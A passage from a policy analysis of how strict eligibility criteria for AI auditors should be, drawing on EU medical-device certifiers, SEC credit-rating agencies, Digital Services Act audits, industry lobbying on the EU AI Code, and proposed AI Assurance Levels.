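Incomplete applications also contributed to the delay. In summer 2024, three-quarters of product certifications took more than a year, according to *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices*, an overview from a certifier's point of view. Three-quarters of certifiers reported that the applications they received were at most half complete. Certifiers have an interest in blaming manufacturers, but adding more certifiers would not by itself have improved the applications.

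The shortage also seems to have eased. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that certifiers had cut staff because they had less work. The rules therefore didn't leave Europe permanently short of certifiers, but recovery took years. In 2024, seven years after the regulation entered into force, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* still listed the number and capacity of certifiers among the obstacles to medical software.

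It is less clear that the rules favoured large certifiers. Team-NB's 41 members had issued 17,260 certificates under the new rules by the end of 2025. Of these members, 33 had issued fewer than 300 each, so the other eight had issued at least 43 per cent of the total. The market is concentrated, but it may have been just as concentrated before the new rules.

A similar fall would do more damage in AI, because if a new rule cut 36 auditing organisations to 12, some specialties might have no auditors left. However, Europe's shortage arose because manufacturers needed a certificate that only approved certifiers could issue. No AI rule adopted so far requires both regular audits and prior approval of auditors. The proposed Great American AI Act would require both, so Europe's experience is most relevant to its drafters.

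### How long a shortage can last before it outweighs the benefit

Researchers can measure certifier shortages and late certificates much more easily than they can count the dangerous devices that a better certifier would have caught. The European case therefore shows the drawbacks of strict criteria fairly clearly, but not whether the benefits outweighed them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the shortage matters. Suppose six developers each have one serious fault a year for an auditor to find. Under loose criteria, all six get an audit, and each auditor has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault, so the audits find an average of 3.6 faults a year. Strict criteria raise the chance to 80 per cent but initially leave enough auditors for only three developers, so the audits find 2.4. Once there are enough auditors for all six developers, the audits find 4.8.

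If the shortage lasts one year, the strict criteria make up for it by the end of the second year. If it lasts five years, that takes until the end of the tenth, and by then the developers and their models may have changed so much that the comparison is of little use.

The result also depends on whether the three developers without a qualified auditor can use one who meets only the looser criteria. If they can, the audits find 4.2 faults a year during the shortage, which is already better than 3.6. This works only if the weaker auditors are reserved for developers who cannot get a qualified one. If every developer could choose a weaker auditor, all six might do so, and the strict criteria would achieve nothing.

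### Credit raters and the first platform audits

American rules on credit-rating agencies more clearly protected incumbents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies to set how much capital brokers had to hold. It accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch from the start. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

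The SEC decided whether to recognise a rating agency mainly by whether investors already widely accepted its ratings, not by a detailed list of qualifications. New agencies could hardly meet this very open criterion because investors had a regulatory reason to prefer the agencies that the SEC already recognised.

In 2006 Congress replaced this practice with registration under written conditions. Most applicants had to supply statements from ten large investors who had used their ratings for at least three years, and the SEC had 90 days to grant an application or begin proceedings to refuse it. By 2008 there were ten recognised agencies. Easier entry did little to weaken the position of the original three, which still account for more than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings.

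Illinois could repeat the SEC's mistake if developers interpret "demonstrated competence" as having already done similar work. SB 813 might also help established firms, because the Californian agency must align its criteria with existing professional audit and assurance standards as far as practicable. That should make audits easier to compare, but a small evaluation laboratory would have to learn standards that accountants already know.

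The EU's Digital Services Act is a more recent comparison. Its first audits, which companies published in 2024, covered 19 large online platforms and search engines. The Act has precise rules on independence. For instance, an auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The Act's criteria for expertise are open-ended, and companies choose and pay their auditors without anyone's prior approval.

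EY, one of the Big Four, audited 7 of the 19 services, five from Google and two from Meta. It was already the financial auditor of both parent companies, but the rule on other services did not disqualify it because that rule applies only to non-audit work. Two of the other auditors were not accounting firms. FTI, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, a small specialist in AI governance, audited Wikipedia.

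EY, an established firm, therefore did very well without an accreditation requirement keeping out competitors. It had plenty of staff and already knew both clients, which probably helped more than the wording of the criteria. One round of audits can't show how EY would have fared under stricter or looser rules, but it suggests that relaxing eligibility criteria alone would not bring small laboratories much work.

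### What industry has objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a Senate hearing in July 2025. It called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that registering auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary that misspells some names, so the details may be unreliable.

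The Chamber objected that clear criteria did not yet exist, which is nearly the opposite of the adaptation argument. A year later it also objected to the seven-member commission that would have written such standards under SB 813. The two positions are compatible if the Chamber wants professional or industry bodies to write the standards, but a legislature could wait a long time for those bodies to finish.

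Microsoft came closer to making the adaptation argument in two papers commenting on drafts of the EU Code. The papers are unsigned, but an entry in Germany's register of lobbyists shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent them to the economics ministry in February and April 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

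The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objects to measures "locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". One example is a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on certain work, which might discourage companies from automating it. The paper also objects to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, but this objection concerns what evaluators may do once they qualify.

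In April, Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that there were few external assessors and no developed standards for judging them, so setting qualifications too early could exclude suitable people with unusual backgrounds. It criticised the proposed qualifications for companies' internal teams, such as a PhD, on the same grounds, noting that researchers may design an evaluation while security engineers run it.

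This is a good argument against requiring a doctorate, and the final Code treats a doctorate only as an indication of expertise. It is a weaker argument for Microsoft's larger request, to make external assessment optional. Microsoft would have encouraged external assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. A company confident in its own staff could have ruled out an external assessment without considering any outside candidate.

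In February 2025, Google's German subsidiary sent the digital ministry a joint paper by several model providers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The paper does not name the companies that endorsed it. The providers also wanted external assessment to be optional, but asked for demanding criteria for the assessors, including demonstrated expertise, robust security and "genuine impartiality and objectivity".

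Strict criteria burden a developer very little if the audit is optional, because a shortage of qualified assessors gives it a reason to skip the audit. The companies also wanted to explain their choice of assessor only if the AI Office asked, and to stop assessors from publishing their results. Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether a company had applied the criteria fairly. The final Code went against the companies on the main point. It requires external evaluation in most cases, and companies must explain their choice of assessor in their report to the AI Office.

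Developers know a great deal about which skills are changing, so regulators should consult them about technical criteria. Regulators should be more cautious about developers' views on how strict the criteria should be. The joint paper suggests that companies may not mind strict criteria as long as they can decline the audit.

### Keeping the criteria up to date

Scheduling reviews of the criteria is the simplest remedy. SB 813 requires regular reviews but sets no dates, so a busy agency could postpone them. It would be better to review the technical criteria every year and the independence rules every five years, with an extra technical review after any serious incident.

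Each review would give developers and auditors another chance to lobby for weaker criteria. This is a particular risk in California, where engineers from AI companies will sit on the working groups. Reviewing the independence rules less often would help protect them.

Checking that approved auditors still meet the criteria also takes time. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes a plan to reassess medical-device certifiers fully after five years instead of three. The plan would give certifiers more time for their clients, but a certifier whose work had deteriorated could continue for two more years before a full reassessment. If California designated 20 auditors, it would have to reassess about seven a year on a three-year cycle and four on a five-year cycle. Three more reassessments a year seem manageable, given how quickly a good auditor's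 methods can go out of date in this field.

### Admitting newcomers for a trial period

Under **provisional designation**, a new auditor could start work before meeting every criterion. For example, an agency could let a promising laboratory do two audits in 12 months while an established auditor repeated part of each. Officials could then judge the laboratory on its track record. Such a record would have helped the credit-rating agencies that the SEC kept out.

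Experience with medical devices suggests that officials might not make much use of a power to approve new auditors provisionally. EU certifiers may approve a device subject to conditions, such as restrictions on its use or further monitoring after release. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* found that they seldom do so and may be rejecting applications with weak evidence instead. Certifiers also differed greatly in how they used conditions, and may not routinely track the details. These decisions concerned devices rather than auditors, but an official who provisionally approved a new auditor would face much the same risk of blame if something went wrong.

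The main drawback for accountability is that organisations that had not yet proved their competence would audit real developers. Readers might also overlook the word "provisional", so the audit report should state the auditor's status on its first page. The designation should expire automatically unless the agency confirms it, and it should not be renewable for a second provisional year. Europe's repeated extensions for medical devices show how easily temporary arrangements can last longer than planned.

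### Using specialists who do not meet every criterion

**Mixed teams** let an audit use new expertise without requiring every expert to meet all the criteria for an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles, such as technical analysis. They also want to train academics, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills but no auditing experience. If a new kind of attack appeared, a lead auditor could bring in the researcher who discovered it without waiting for anyone to revise the criteria.

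The same approach could apply to shareholdings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company under audit, while other team members disclose any they hold. This would allow a former employee who can't sell her shares to contribute. She would still have some influence over the evidence while standing to gain from a favourable report, so another team member should check her work.

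Mixed teams make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. A lead auditor could also act as a front for a subcontractor who does nearly all the work and could not have qualified alone. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. The signature would mean more if the report also listed who did each part of the audit, because readers could then see how much of the work the lead auditor had done.

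### Different criteria for different audits

An agency could also **tie its criteria to the type of audit**. The criteria for auditors who compare release dates with approval dates could stay the same for a decade, while those for auditors who test a model's hacking ability could change every year. A biology laboratory would not need to show it could audit a company's finances, so more organisations would qualify for each kind of work than if every auditor had to be able to do everything.

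Dividing an audit among specialists is a problem if nobody looks at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. For example, a specialist might correctly conclude that a developer's flagship chatbot is well controlled, while a riskier internal model has much weaker safeguards and access to more tools. Three specialists could each write an accurate report without examining the internal model.

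Developers might also exploit the boundaries between categories. A developer could describe a difficult assessment of its safeguards as a simple compliance check, then hire an auditor who meets only the easier criteria. The agency could prevent this by deciding which category applies before the developer chooses an auditor, and by requiring a lead auditor to list the models and systems that no specialist covered.

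### Matching criteria to AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues link the auditor's qualifications to how much confidence readers can place in the audit's conclusion. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | Who may audit | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One evaluation organisation or a small team that discloses its conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between a company's documents and its practice; deliberate concealment |
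| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Accredited organisations with cooling-off periods and varied sources of income | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors that depend on no single client and keep consulting separate | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Accredited lead auditors with specialist subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

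At AAL-1, the auditor tests a particular system and mostly relies on what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, it also interviews staff, examines internal records and repeats some of the company's tests. An AAL-3 auditor can investigate anything that concerns it. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is actively trying to deceive it, such as verifying a treaty between the United States and China.

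In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with enough investment. They were uncertain when the two higher levels would be possible. They proposed making AAL-1 the minimum for all frontier AI for now, and wanted the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

The levels address fairly well the worry that strict criteria would exclude newcomers. A new laboratory with one excellent method could work at AAL-1 without accreditation, and its reports would state clearly how limited their conclusions were. Stricter criteria would apply only to auditors who wanted to draw stronger conclusions. An agency could also update the methods for each level without changing what the level means to readers.

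The lowest level, AAL-1, weakens accountability. A developer could buy a three-week AAL-1 audit and announce, without stating the level, that independent experts had audited its model. The auditor might have found no evidence of dangerous hacking abilities because it lacked the time or access to elicit them. Brundage and colleagues accept that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, so it might be better to call it a limited assessment.

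A law that used the levels would need to specify which one developers had to reach. The Illinois Act doesn't mention them, but it requires auditors to examine internal controls and check whether the company followed its framework, which is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. Price is a poor reason to choose the lower level, since even $1 million would be a tiny share of revenue for any company that has to be audited in Illinois.

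AAL-2 auditors should be accredited, but nobody yet accredits organisations specifically to audit frontier developers. If a legislature made AAL-2 compulsory now, it would create a shortage of auditors like the one Europe had for medical devices. It could adopt AAL-2's rules on cooling-off periods and sources of income first, and require accreditation only once enough auditors in each specialty had obtained it. Until then, developers could hire auditors whose competence no outside body had confirmed, so the legislature should also set a date for deciding whether the delay was still justified.
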